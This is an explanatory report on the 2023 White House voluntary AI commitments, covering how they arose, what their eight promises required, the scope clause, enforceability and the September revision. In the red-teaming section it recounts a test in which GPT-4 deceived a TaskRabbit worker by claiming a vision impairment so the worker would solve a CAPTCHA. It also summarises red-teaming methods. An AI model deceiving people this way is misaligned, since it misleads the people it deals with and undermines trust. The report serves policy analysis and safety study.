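# The 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments: from seven to fifteen companies, and how well they were kept

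## How the commitments came about, to July 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House about how they would test, secure and report on their systems. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed a revised text on 12 September 2023, bringing the total to fifteen, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The promises had no legal force, and the White House presented them from the start as a step towards laws that Congress had yet to write.

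### Models, weights and red-teaming

The promises concern generative models, which are programs that produce new text, images, sound or computer code on request. Developers often build a text model in two stages. First they train it to predict the next word across a large body of text from the internet. Then they adjust it so that its answers come closer to what human raters prefer. OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, outlined these stages in March 2023 in the *GPT-4 System Card*, its safety document for the model GPT-4. The result is a very large set of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's permission, which makes the weights worth stealing.

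A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, lists as examples GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or behave dangerously. A company can use its own staff (internal red-teaming) or outsiders (external red-teaming). OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes one external test. Before releasing the model, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The centre wanted to know whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help, so its researchers connected it to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies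 of itself. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved (the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors). The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

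Overall, the centre found that the versions it tried were ineffective at copying themselves, a milder result than the anecdote suggests. But its researchers could not test the version that OpenAI released or train the model further for the task, and OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require doing both.

### What the companies already tested

A company can keep a promise by carrying on as before, so judging the promises later depends a good deal on how much of this was happening before anyone signed.

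OpenAI's practice is the best documented. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month. It eventually recruited more than 50, in fields including chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. The experts tested a version, OpenAI added safeguards, and the experts tested it again. Some of them compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on the same questions about weapons and found that the model saved several hours of research in some cases, though they could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. Security specialists found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. Another tester linked the model to a literature search, a molecule database and a supplier's catalogue, and used these tools with it to find purchasable alternatives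 to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI warned that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

OpenAI acknowledged that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation and that its expert testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It had also chosen the testers and decided what they could see.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had used a different method. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company paid 324 American crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The company collected 38,961 attacks and published them for others to study. It compared models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion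 parameters, under four safety treatments. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while size made no clear difference with the other treatments. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and the researchers did not know what expertise any of the workers had. This kind of testing is good at finding offensive or unethical replies but poor at finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

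Ganguli and colleagues mention that domain experts had already red-teamed DALL-E 2, and that earlier research had used one language model to attack another, with no human tester. Google described its own red team in a 2023 article, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists in its references.

The first commitment, on red-teaming, names five areas for special attention: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the use of tools; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. Four months earlier, OpenAI's card had already covered all five. The commitment added a promise to do such testing for every major release within its scope. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* said more broadly at the time that the companies might already be following most of what they had pledged. A red-teaming report from OpenAI or Anthropic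 dated after July 2023 is therefore, taken alone, poor evidence that signing changed anything.

### From ChatGPT to the July announcement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, traced the administration's whole burst of activity on AI to the shock the chatbot caused. Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show him the technology. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March, saying it had spent six months on work that drew on its adversarial testing (quoted in Willison, 2023). Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, described a demonstration in April at which Biden watched ChatGPT at work and saw AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, as well as deepfake videos of himself. The two accounts may describe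 different demonstrations, or one of them may have the date wrong. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, later described the president as "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" in an interview that Fortune (2023) carried.

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Harris told them that companies had an "ethical, moral and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products (SFist, *Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Sam Altman Summoned to White House*, 2023). Biden dropped in and asked the executives to "educate us" about the protections society most needed (MeriTalk, *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*).

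The White House readout (2023) lists openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate their safety, and protection against attackers among the subjects discussed. The executives committed only to further talks in May, but the July promises covered all three subjects. Altman told reporters after the May meeting that the two sides were "surprisingly on the same page", according to The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have 'moral duty' on AI*.

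The White House described the next eleven weeks in its fact sheet of 21 July, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Officials held a further meeting with the companies, at the companies' request, on cybersecurity threats. Biden met experts and researchers in San Francisco in June, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. Officials also consulted twenty other governments about the commitments, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Chile.

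It is less clear who wrote the text. OpenAI described a process "coordinated by the White House", and the Associated Press called the result "brokered" by the administration, but neither description shows which side proposed a given sentence. The first commitment overlaps with OpenAI's system card, which is consistent with a text that drew heavily on what the companies were already doing. However, either OpenAI's staff or officials who had read the card could have suggested the list.

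The seven companies sent representatives to the White House on 21 July. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) lists them as Amodei for Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman for Inflection, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Brad Smith for Microsoft, Kent Walker for Google, Nick Clegg for Meta, and Adam Selipsky, who ran Amazon's cloud business. Only Amodei and Suleyman led their whole companies. Zakrzewski (2023), in the Washington Post, called the pledge the White House's most ambitious step so far on the risks of AI.

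### Why these seven, and what each side wanted

An administration official said that the May meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products (Mollman, 2023, *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited to its A.I. summit*). Meta was not invited, although its chief executive was by then describing AI as the company's largest single investment. By July the group included Meta, Amazon and Inflection, a startup that had recently raised $1.3 billion. In its fact sheet, the White House called all seven "leading AI companies" without saying what qualified a company as leading. Its examples of frontier models came from only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon.

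The White House wanted speed most of all. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, told Axios that the government had been slow to respond to social media and that this time "we cannot chase this technology" (*Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority*, 2023). His two main concerns were national security, including biological threats and cyberattacks, and harm to consumers through scams, lost privacy and discrimination. Biden made the same comparison with social media at the announcement, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The Washington Times (2023) gave a less flattering but compatible explanation, that the administration wanted to be seen acting while Congress debated.

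The evidence for the companies' motives is thin, since it comes mostly from their own statements. OpenAI wrote that the commitments would contribute "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws, and that it would invest in research to inform regulation. A company that supplies the practices has some influence over what a later law requires. Altman had already urged Congress in May to regulate the industry (Keegan, 2023, *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*). Suleyman called the announcement a "small but positive first step" in a post quoted by VentureBeat.

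Critics suspected a more self-interested motive. In Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), an NPR report, the University of Washington political economist Victor Menaldo argued that established firms like such arrangements because they can shape the rules to suit themselves while newcomers have no say. An Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) ran on the day of the announcement reported a similar worry among smaller competitors, but about the cost of complying with regulation. Regulation seems the better target, because a voluntary pledge costs nothing to a startup that has not signed it, and where this one mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful than any already released. Menaldo's objection has force if the pledge later becomes the template for a law, which is roughly what both the White House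 and OpenAI said they hoped for.

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that companies with money at stake belonged in the conversation but should not be in charge of it. Harris's meeting with labour and civil rights leaders partly addresses her objection, though those groups signed nothing and the White House did not report what they had asked for.

### Promises before rules

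The United States had no national AI statute in July 2023, and none was close. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was planning at least nine forums for September and October to teach senators about AI before they legislated. The administration was preparing an executive order, which Biden signed that October, but in the meantime it could get only voluntary promises from companies.

Officials acknowledged that the commitments were not enough. "We will need legislation", Zients told Axios, both to bring experts into government and to gain the authority to hold companies accountable. In the text, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. There was no expiry date, so if Congress did nothing, this temporary measure would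 stay in place indefinitely.

The commitments lacked a clear means of enforcement. Zients told NPR that the government would use "every lever" it had, but Michigan Public reported no exact outline of how the government could hold a company to its word. James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, said history suggested that many technology companies do not "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House on AI policy, was more hopeful. He told VentureBeat that even a voluntary effort helps an organisation work out how to organise its AI governance, and shows that safeguards need not end innovation. His argument depends on companies changing how they work, not on penalties, but some were already doing much of what they had promised.

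## What the July 2023 text required

The White House published two documents about the commitments on 21 July 2023, and they differ in places. The fact sheet, which AGORA reproduces, covers each commitment in a sentence or two. The longer document contains the commitments themselves, so anyone judging a company's conduct has to use its wording. Commitments 1 and 2 fall under safety, 3 and 4 under security, and the other four under trust.

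| | Subject | Main verbs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | "commit to" developing a testing regime |
| 2 | Sharing information about risks | "work toward" sharing; "commit to establish or join" a forum |
| 3 | Protecting unreleased model weights | "will treat" the weights as core intellectual property |
| 4 | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | "commit to establishing" bounties, contests or prizes, or widening existing ones |
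| 5 | Marking AI-generated sound and images | "agree to develop" mechanisms |
| 6 | Public reports on new models | "commit to publish" |
| 7 | Research on societal risks | "commit generally" |
| 8 | AI for society's greatest challenges | "agree to support" |

How easily a commitment can be checked depends on its verb. It is possible to check whether a company has a bounty programme or has published a report. "Work toward" and "commit generally" leave almost nothing to check, because nearly any activity in the right area would satisfy them.

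### The red-teaming promise

The heading of commitment 1 covers "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. In the paragraph below it, the companies commit to developing a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" that draws on "independent domain experts", for "all major public releases of new models within scope".

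The words after "all" narrow the commitment. It does not cover a model that a company uses only in-house, because that is not a public release. The White House did not define "major" or explain whether an upgrade to an existing model counts as new. It also left "independent" undefined. A company could choose its experts, pay them and have them sign confidentiality agreements, and still call them independent because they work elsewhere. OpenAI had picked its own testers for GPT-4 and could have done so again under the commitment.

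In designing the regime, companies must give "significant attention" to five areas:

- Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways a system could make it easier to develop, acquire or use a weapon. Nuclear weapons are not on the July list, although OpenAI had recruited specialists in nuclear risks to test GPT-4.
- Cyber capabilities, such as helping someone to find or exploit software flaws. Companies may keep such abilities in a product, since defenders can use them too.
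- Tool use and interaction with other systems, including the capacity to control physical systems.
- Self-replication, meaning a model's capacity to make copies of itself.
- Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

Outsiders immediately disagreed about whether all of these items belonged in the text. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023), the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender objected to the items on tool use and self-replication, saying they did not sound "like grounded thinking about actual risks". She suspected that they came from a fantasy about language models becoming a machine that takes over. The Center for AI Safety strongly supported the commitments in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and specifically mentioned self-replication.

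Bender's objection fits self-replication better than tool use. The Alignment Research Center had found the versions of GPT-4 it tried ineffective at copying themselves. But researchers had already used GPT-4 to build a system that could plan and carry out scientific experiments, some of which involved synthesising chemical weapons. Caleb Withers mentioned this work in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a line-by-line commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Even for self-replication, a negative result has some use, since the test is repeated to notice when a later model passes it.

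Under commitment 1, the companies also promised to advance research on interpretability (how AI systems arrive at their decisions) and on making systems harder to misuse. They further promised to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" to the public, meaning their testing methods rather than the results, which come under commitment 6.

In the fact sheet, the companies commit to testing their systems "before their release", but commitment 1 mentions only a testing regime "for" major releases. Other passages do suggest that testing should come first. The White House's introduction to the longer document describes a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, and the reports in commitment 6 must cover tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", which would make little sense after launch. The intention is clear enough, but a company that finished its testing late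 would not have broken the words of commitment 1. Paul Barrett of New York University, quoted in VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*, singled out thorough testing before release for praise, which matches the fact sheet's wording rather than commitment 1's.

Commitment 1 also did not specify which version of a model outsiders would test. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research group GovAI, asked whether external experts would test the model as it stood just before release or an earlier version that might still change. The Alignment Research Center had been limited to earlier versions of GPT-4, and commitment 1 would not have prevented this.

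### Reports, information sharing and bounties

Commitment 6 is the firmest of the eight. The companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, covering their safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on matters such as fairness, and the results of adversarial testing. The one explicit exception is that they need to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". This is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would itself be dangerous. But the company alone decides what is responsible, and the findings it may withhold are the ones that matter most to national security.

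Lawyers at WilmerHale noted that the commitment does not specify how often the reports must appear or how detailed they must be. In *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, the London law firm Slaughter and May noted that several of the companies already published some information about their models but withheld the rest, citing competition and safety. The firm wondered whether the commitment would make them release more than they were happy to.

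Commitment 6 also affects how far anyone can check the rest. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that it is the only commitment under which the companies agreed to make information public. The procedures they promised to disclose under commitment 1 go into the reports required by commitment 6. A company could therefore guard its weights well and share warnings with its rivals, publish nothing about either, and still meet those commitments.

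Commitment 2 combines a firm duty with weaker language. Its heading commits companies only to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The body firmly commits them to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. But the forum only "can" facilitate the sharing of information about threats, so a company that joins one and shares nothing has still kept the firm part of the commitment.

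Ee and O'Brien record that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI acted on this point five days after the announcement by launching the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety standards, without Amazon, Meta or Inflection. Ee and O'Brien also thought the White House's endorsement might reassure competing companies, which had reason to fear antitrust law if they cooperated on safety.

Commitment 4 deals with flaws that survive red-teaming. Companies promised either to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who responsibly report weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include their AI systems in existing bug bounty programmes. Such programmes traditionally pay for ordinary security holes, such as a way into someone else's account, and a company can add a chatbot to one without paying for reports that the chatbot will explain how to make a weapon. A year later,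 the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies".

Michael Depp, in the CNAS commentary, also saw a difficulty with models whose weights people can download. When a model runs only on its maker's computers, the maker can fix a reported flaw for everyone. Once people have downloaded the weights, each of them has to fix their own copy, and a badly handled report may just help attackers find the flaw.

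### Weights, watermarks and the general promises

Under commitment 3, companies limit access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs require it, keep the weights in a secure environment and run a programme to detect insider threats. The standard for that programme is the protection each company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with poor security overall can meet it with a weak programme. The companies also had reason enough of their own to guard the weights, since training a frontier system cost tens of millions of dollars, as Tim Fist of CNAS noted.

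Deliberate release of model weights was a harder question. The fact sheet mentions releasing weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", a line that Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, called "a gaping hole". Meta had released its Llama 2 models the week before, and an uncensored version of one of them was online within a day. The longer document omits that line. It commits companies to protecting weights from theft and leaks but lets them decide whether to release them. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised, since Meta had chosen to publish some of its most advanced models while most of the others were reluctant to, so the seven companies would have struggled to agree on a rule.

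Commitment 5 covers watermarks, which are hidden marks in a file, and provenance data, which records where the file came from. The companies agreed to develop one or both for sound and images, along with tools to check whether content came from their own systems. The mark should identify the service but need not identify the user. The commitment does not cover text, although the fact sheet refers generally to helping users know "when content is AI generated". Withers called this omission a missed opportunity, because the most powerful systems of the day mainly produced text. He also warned that people can usually defeat a watermark by editing the content. A less obvious weakness is that the promise applies only to systems a company introduces after developing its watermark, and sets no deadline for developing one.

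The last two commitments are broad statements of purpose. In commitment 7, the companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. When Wang and colleagues tried to turn this into a test, they had to ask what would count as satisfactory protection of children. Under commitment 8, the companies agree to support AI research on problems such as climate change and early cancer detection, train students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's notice *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) condenses commitment 8 to "greater deployment of advanced AI systems", which hardly restrains a company that sells AI.

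### Which models counted

Five of the eight commitments (1, 3, 4, 5 and 6) contain the phrase "in scope" or "within scope". The scope clause limits these five to generative models "that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and lists five existing models, including GPT-4, as examples of what a new model would have to surpass. The other three, on information sharing, societal research and society's greatest challenges, don't have this limit but use the loosest verbs, so the commitments an outsider could best check cover the fewest models.

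In practice, a general-purpose model had to surpass GPT-4 to be covered in July 2023. Fist described GPT-4 as the best such system available and concluded that a new model only as good would fall outside the commitments. The White House's examples include no model from Meta or Inflection, which suggests that their best models trailed GPT-4. If so, either company could have released a model much better than its previous best, but no better than GPT-4, without the commitments requiring outside testing or a public report.

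Fist thought the clause also left out systems built for a narrow purpose. In the same commentary, Withers cites researchers who "inverted" an AI tool for discovering medicines, so that it found thousands of potential chemical weapons instead. Chemical weapons are in the first of the five risk areas in commitment 1, but the commitment probably wouldn't cover a tool of that kind at all. Fist accepted the omission as practical, because far more organisations can build narrow systems than frontier ones, and getting promises from all of them would be close to impossible.

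The clause is also ambiguous, because "current" could mean current on 21 July 2023 or current at the time of each release. On the first reading, the threshold is fixed, and any later model that beats GPT-4 is within scope even if better models are already available. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine seems to have read it this way, since its *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* says the commitments would apply only to "the next generation" of models. On the second reading, the threshold rises with every advance, and a model is within scope only if it beats everything already available.

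Suppose one company releases a model far stronger than GPT-4 in March, and a rival releases a slightly weaker one in May. If the threshold is fixed, both models require outside testing and a public report. If it rises with each stronger release, only the March model does. A company with a record-breaking model could then avoid these requirements by waiting for a rival to release a stronger one first.

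The fixed bar seems the better reading. The White House tied the phrase "currently released models" to products that people could use that summer, and a promise that exempted every model weaker than the current leader would do little for safety, since a model does not become less dangerous because a stronger one exists. But a company could reasonably argue for the narrower reading, in which the bar rises as stronger models are released, because the named models are only examples and the promises were made for an indefinite period, over which the meaning of "current" would naturally change.

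Under either reading, it is unclear how to measure "overall more powerful". A model that was the best in the world at biology but mediocre at everything else could fall outside the clause. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by judging each company on its flagship model, partly because the July clause names several flagships. But the clause covers only models more powerful than those it names, so the named flagships are outside it. Judging a company on its flagship is easiest to defend if that model had overtaken GPT-4 and the clause's threshold is fixed. The September text replaced the industry frontier with each company's own most advanced model as the point of comparison.

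### What the text left out

Under the July 2023 text, a company could invite two outside specialists to test an early version of a model for a day, release a later version whatever they found, and publish a report that left out the worst results on the grounds that disclosing them would be irresponsible. Critics might object that this was not a "multi-faceted" or "detailed" regime, but the document gives no standard for deciding whether it was.

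Most of the missing standards concern testing. The document does not set a number of testers, a minimum time for their work or a level of access to the model. WilmerHale observed that it also does not specify a common series of tests or benchmarks. Without common tests there could be no pass mark, and two companies could both report successful red-teaming after quite different testing.

The commitments also set no consequence for a bad red-teaming result. Ee and O'Brien found it natural to assume that the findings would inform the decision to release a model, but nothing in the text links the two. A company doesn't have to brief its senior managers on the results before they decide, or hold back a model that does badly. This is arguably the largest omission, because red-teaming protects the public only if someone acts on the findings.

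The commitments set no deadlines. Morar and Trivedi (2023), who worked at New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy group, called for target dates for the watermarks and the public reports in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*. They argued that without these dates, companies competing fiercely to release products would have little reason to put transparency first. They also asked for interim reports, independent audits, and penalties that companies and civil society groups would define together. The commitments provide for none of these, and mention civil society only in commitment 2, where companies engage with it "as appropriate".

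Fist wanted companies to have a way to prove that they had done enough, mainly for security, where there is "a big difference between doing something on paper" and doing it well enough to reduce the risk. Two years later, Wang and colleagues identified the same gap as the main flaw in the design, since nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done.

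### Legal force

The commitments are not based on any statute or agency rule. They do not appear to be a contract either, since the government gives nothing in exchange for the companies' promises. AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, classifies them as a document enacted by private companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that officials and company executives negotiated them without public deliberation or legislative authority.

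The clause on how long the commitments last is also loose. The companies say only that they "intend" to keep them until there are "regulations covering substantially the same issues". An intention is weaker than an undertaking, so a company that withdrew early could say its intentions had changed. The White House did not specify whether the regulations had to be federal or whether a state or foreign law would count. It is also unclear whether a rule on testing alone would end all eight commitments, only the first, or none. Whether any later rule has met the condition therefore depends on how the clause is interpreted.

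Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, another law firm's commentary, suggests that the promises might forestall regulation, because Congress might feel less urgency if companies were behaving well on their own. The commitments would then stay in effect longer, since only regulation ends them.

Some lawyers nevertheless thought the promises could be legally enforced. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the agency's test for deception, restated in July 2026, is whether a material statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A statement is material if it could affect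 a consumer's choices.

*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, from the law firm Kelley Drye, makes the fullest case for using this power. Senior figures from all seven companies publicly affirmed the promises at the White House. Some companies then repeated them to their own audiences, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints the entire list. The FTC has treated broken promises as deception before, even when the promises were voluntary. It brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The FTC also considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so careful hedging protects a company less than a contract lawyer might expect. State authorities have almost identical powers.

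Kelley Drye thought the promises to test for the listed risks and to report on capabilities and limitations were specific enough to act on immediately. Davis Wright Tremaine took a similar but more cautious view, that breaking the commitments "could expose" a company to action under Section 5. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, added in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) that testing and reporting create documents the FTC could use as evidence.

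Several points weigh against this. Kelley Drye itself concedes that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" leave companies leeway, and that they agreed only to what they wanted to, with apparently nothing about training data. It also admits that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, which leave the legal theory untested in court. The precedents are also an imperfect match, because records can show whether a company belongs to a named programme, but whether it gave "significant attention" to self-replication is a matter of opinion.

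The companies also made their promises to the government, and probably few consumers, if any, relied on them when choosing a chatbot. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the agency as saying that companies selling access to AI models must honour commitments "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", but the warning concerned commitments to customers. In a 2026 comment on an FTC proposal about generative AI, ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, stressed the limits of the agency's power to act against deception. It examined what the major AI providers had told the public and concluded that the agency might have no viable case under that proposal. ICLE was not discussing the White House commitments, but the same limits would apply to them.

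The FTC's record on AI partly supports each side. In a later blog post, FTC staff wrote that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books" and listed recent cases over deceptive claims about what products can do, including an AI security scanner and facial recognition software. Commitment 1 concerns what a company did before releasing a product, so the case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is more relevant. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to test the accuracy of a facial recognition system before using it in shops, where it wrongly tagged customers as shoplifters. As the staff describe it, that charge was based on harm to shoppers and did not depend on a voluntary pledge.

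In June 2026, Florida brought a state version of the deception argument. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers by marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable. Its examples include advertisements, social media posts aimed at families, and the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission". If a court accepts that such a general phrase can deceive, a specific promise of outside testing should be easier to use against a company, though advertisements reach consumers far more directly than a White House pledge does. The sixth of the eight commitments looks the most exposed to such a claim, because a missing report is easy to verify. The company could still argue that the commitment never covered its model.

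### Early criticism and the case for starting at once

In the first week, the most common complaint was the lack of enforcement. O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. EPIC said that voluntary commitments were "not enough" for large technology companies and asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules. Bender told Tech Brew that there were "no teeth here".

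She also suggested that the vague wording might reflect what the companies were willing to accept, and she thought the government should not have been compromising with them at all. In the same article, Nonnecke said that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". The complaint about who was involved in drawing up the commitments has persisted. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* assessed voluntary commitments by AI companies, including these, on six dimensions of governance and rated them as failing on four and strained on two. It rated the European Union's AI Act, a binding law, as strained on three and adequate on three.

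Supporters, including O'Brien and Miller, described the pledges as an immediate way to address risks ahead of a longer push for legislation. Several people told Transformer a year later that voluntary commitments were quicker and more flexible than a statute, and let policymakers see how possible rules might work in practice. Fist added that seven companies were enough to matter because they included most of the companies with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems.

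The argument from speed holds for information sharing, since four companies had a forum running within a week. It is weaker for testing. The companies undertook the commitments "immediately", but because of the scope clause, the promises on red-teaming and public reports applied to no product available that day. Those promises would take effect only when a company released something stronger than GPT-4.

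Nonnecke offered a different defence at the end of July, less than a week after Tech Brew reported that she did not expect much from the commitments. She argued that a law forcing AI companies to open their data and models to outsiders might not survive in court, because American judges can treat compulsory disclosure as compelled speech. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a court struck down a Maryland law that made online platforms publish information about the political advertisements they carried. A voluntary promise avoids that problem. Her argument works for the public reports in commitment 6, but she also credited the companies with promising to give auditors and researchers access to data and models through special tools. The July text contains no such promise. The only tools it mentions for outsiders are those in commitment 5, which check whether content came from a company's own system.

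## How the September 2023 text differed

On 12 September 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, hosted eight more companies at the White House. The administration announced a "second round" of voluntary commitments and called them a bridge to government action, since it was still working on the executive order. Schumer held his first AI forum for senators the next day.

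The September signatories sold a wider range of products than the July signatories. Cohere trained language models and sold them to businesses. Stability AI was best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Adobe sold design software such as Photoshop and had recently launched an image generator, Firefly. IBM and Salesforce sold software to large organisations and were adding generative AI to it. Palantir sold data-analysis tools to companies and governments. Akash Jain, the president of its US government business, represented it, according to FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks*. Scale AI prepared labelled data that other developers used to train models, and Nvidia designed the chips they trained on.

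Reporters and lawyers took the September promises for copies of July's. Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023) called the two sets "similar", and the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) described the new one as "mirroring" the old. Nvidia even announced that it supported the eight agreements released in July. The White House had not mentioned any change, and it again summarized the promises without qualification, saying the companies would have their systems tested internally and externally before release.

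The changes are in the longer document, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. At least one signatory, Cohere, noticed them. Its written submission from that October, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), refers to the "Updated Voluntary Commitments".

### The two documents compared

| Passage | July 2023 | September 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preface | A page on companies' duties and the need for binding law | No preface | Slightly looser |
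| Subject of the list | "AI technology" | "generative AI (foundation) model technology" | Slightly narrower |
| Roles | No mention | Responsibilities vary with a company's role, and risk management with each system's capabilities | Looser |
| Scope clause | Models more powerful than the industry frontier, with five examples | Models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, with no examples | Wider for companies behind the frontier |
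| Commitment 1, legal limits | None | Privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations" | Looser |
| Commitment 1, five risk areas | Significant attention to all five | Significant attention "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" | Looser |
| Commitment 2, legal limits | None | Same limits as in commitment 1 | Looser |
| Commitments 3 to 8 | | Identical wording | 3 to 6 cover more models because of the scope clause |

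Without the preface, commitment 6 contains the only remaining hint that companies should finish testing before release.

### Which models the new scope clause covered

The largest difference was in the scope clause, which limits five of the eight commitments. The July text covered only new models that surpassed the industry frontier, which Ee and O'Brien took as a sign that the White House was explicitly targeting frontier models. In September, a signatory's new model had only to be "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company."

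Suppose a single number could measure a model's overall power. The best model on the market scores 100, a smaller developer's best scores 60, and that developer now makes a major release that scores 70. The July clause doesn't commit the developer to outside testing or a public report, because 70 is below the market's best score of 100. The September clause commits it to both, because 70 is above its own previous best of 60.

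The September clause therefore adds the models between a company's own best and the industry's best. For the smaller developer, those are the models above 60 and up to 100. The clause adds nothing for the market leader, whose own best model is the industry's best.

The White House kept the ambiguous word "current", so under either clause the threshold could be fixed on the day a company signs or rise as stronger models appear. In the table below, which lists releases in chronological order, the fixed threshold under the July clause is 100 for every developer. Under the September clause, it is 60 for the smaller developer and 100 for the leader.

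| Release | July, fixed | July, rising | September, fixed | September, rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller developer's model at 70 (own best 60, industry's best 100) | Out | Out | In | In |
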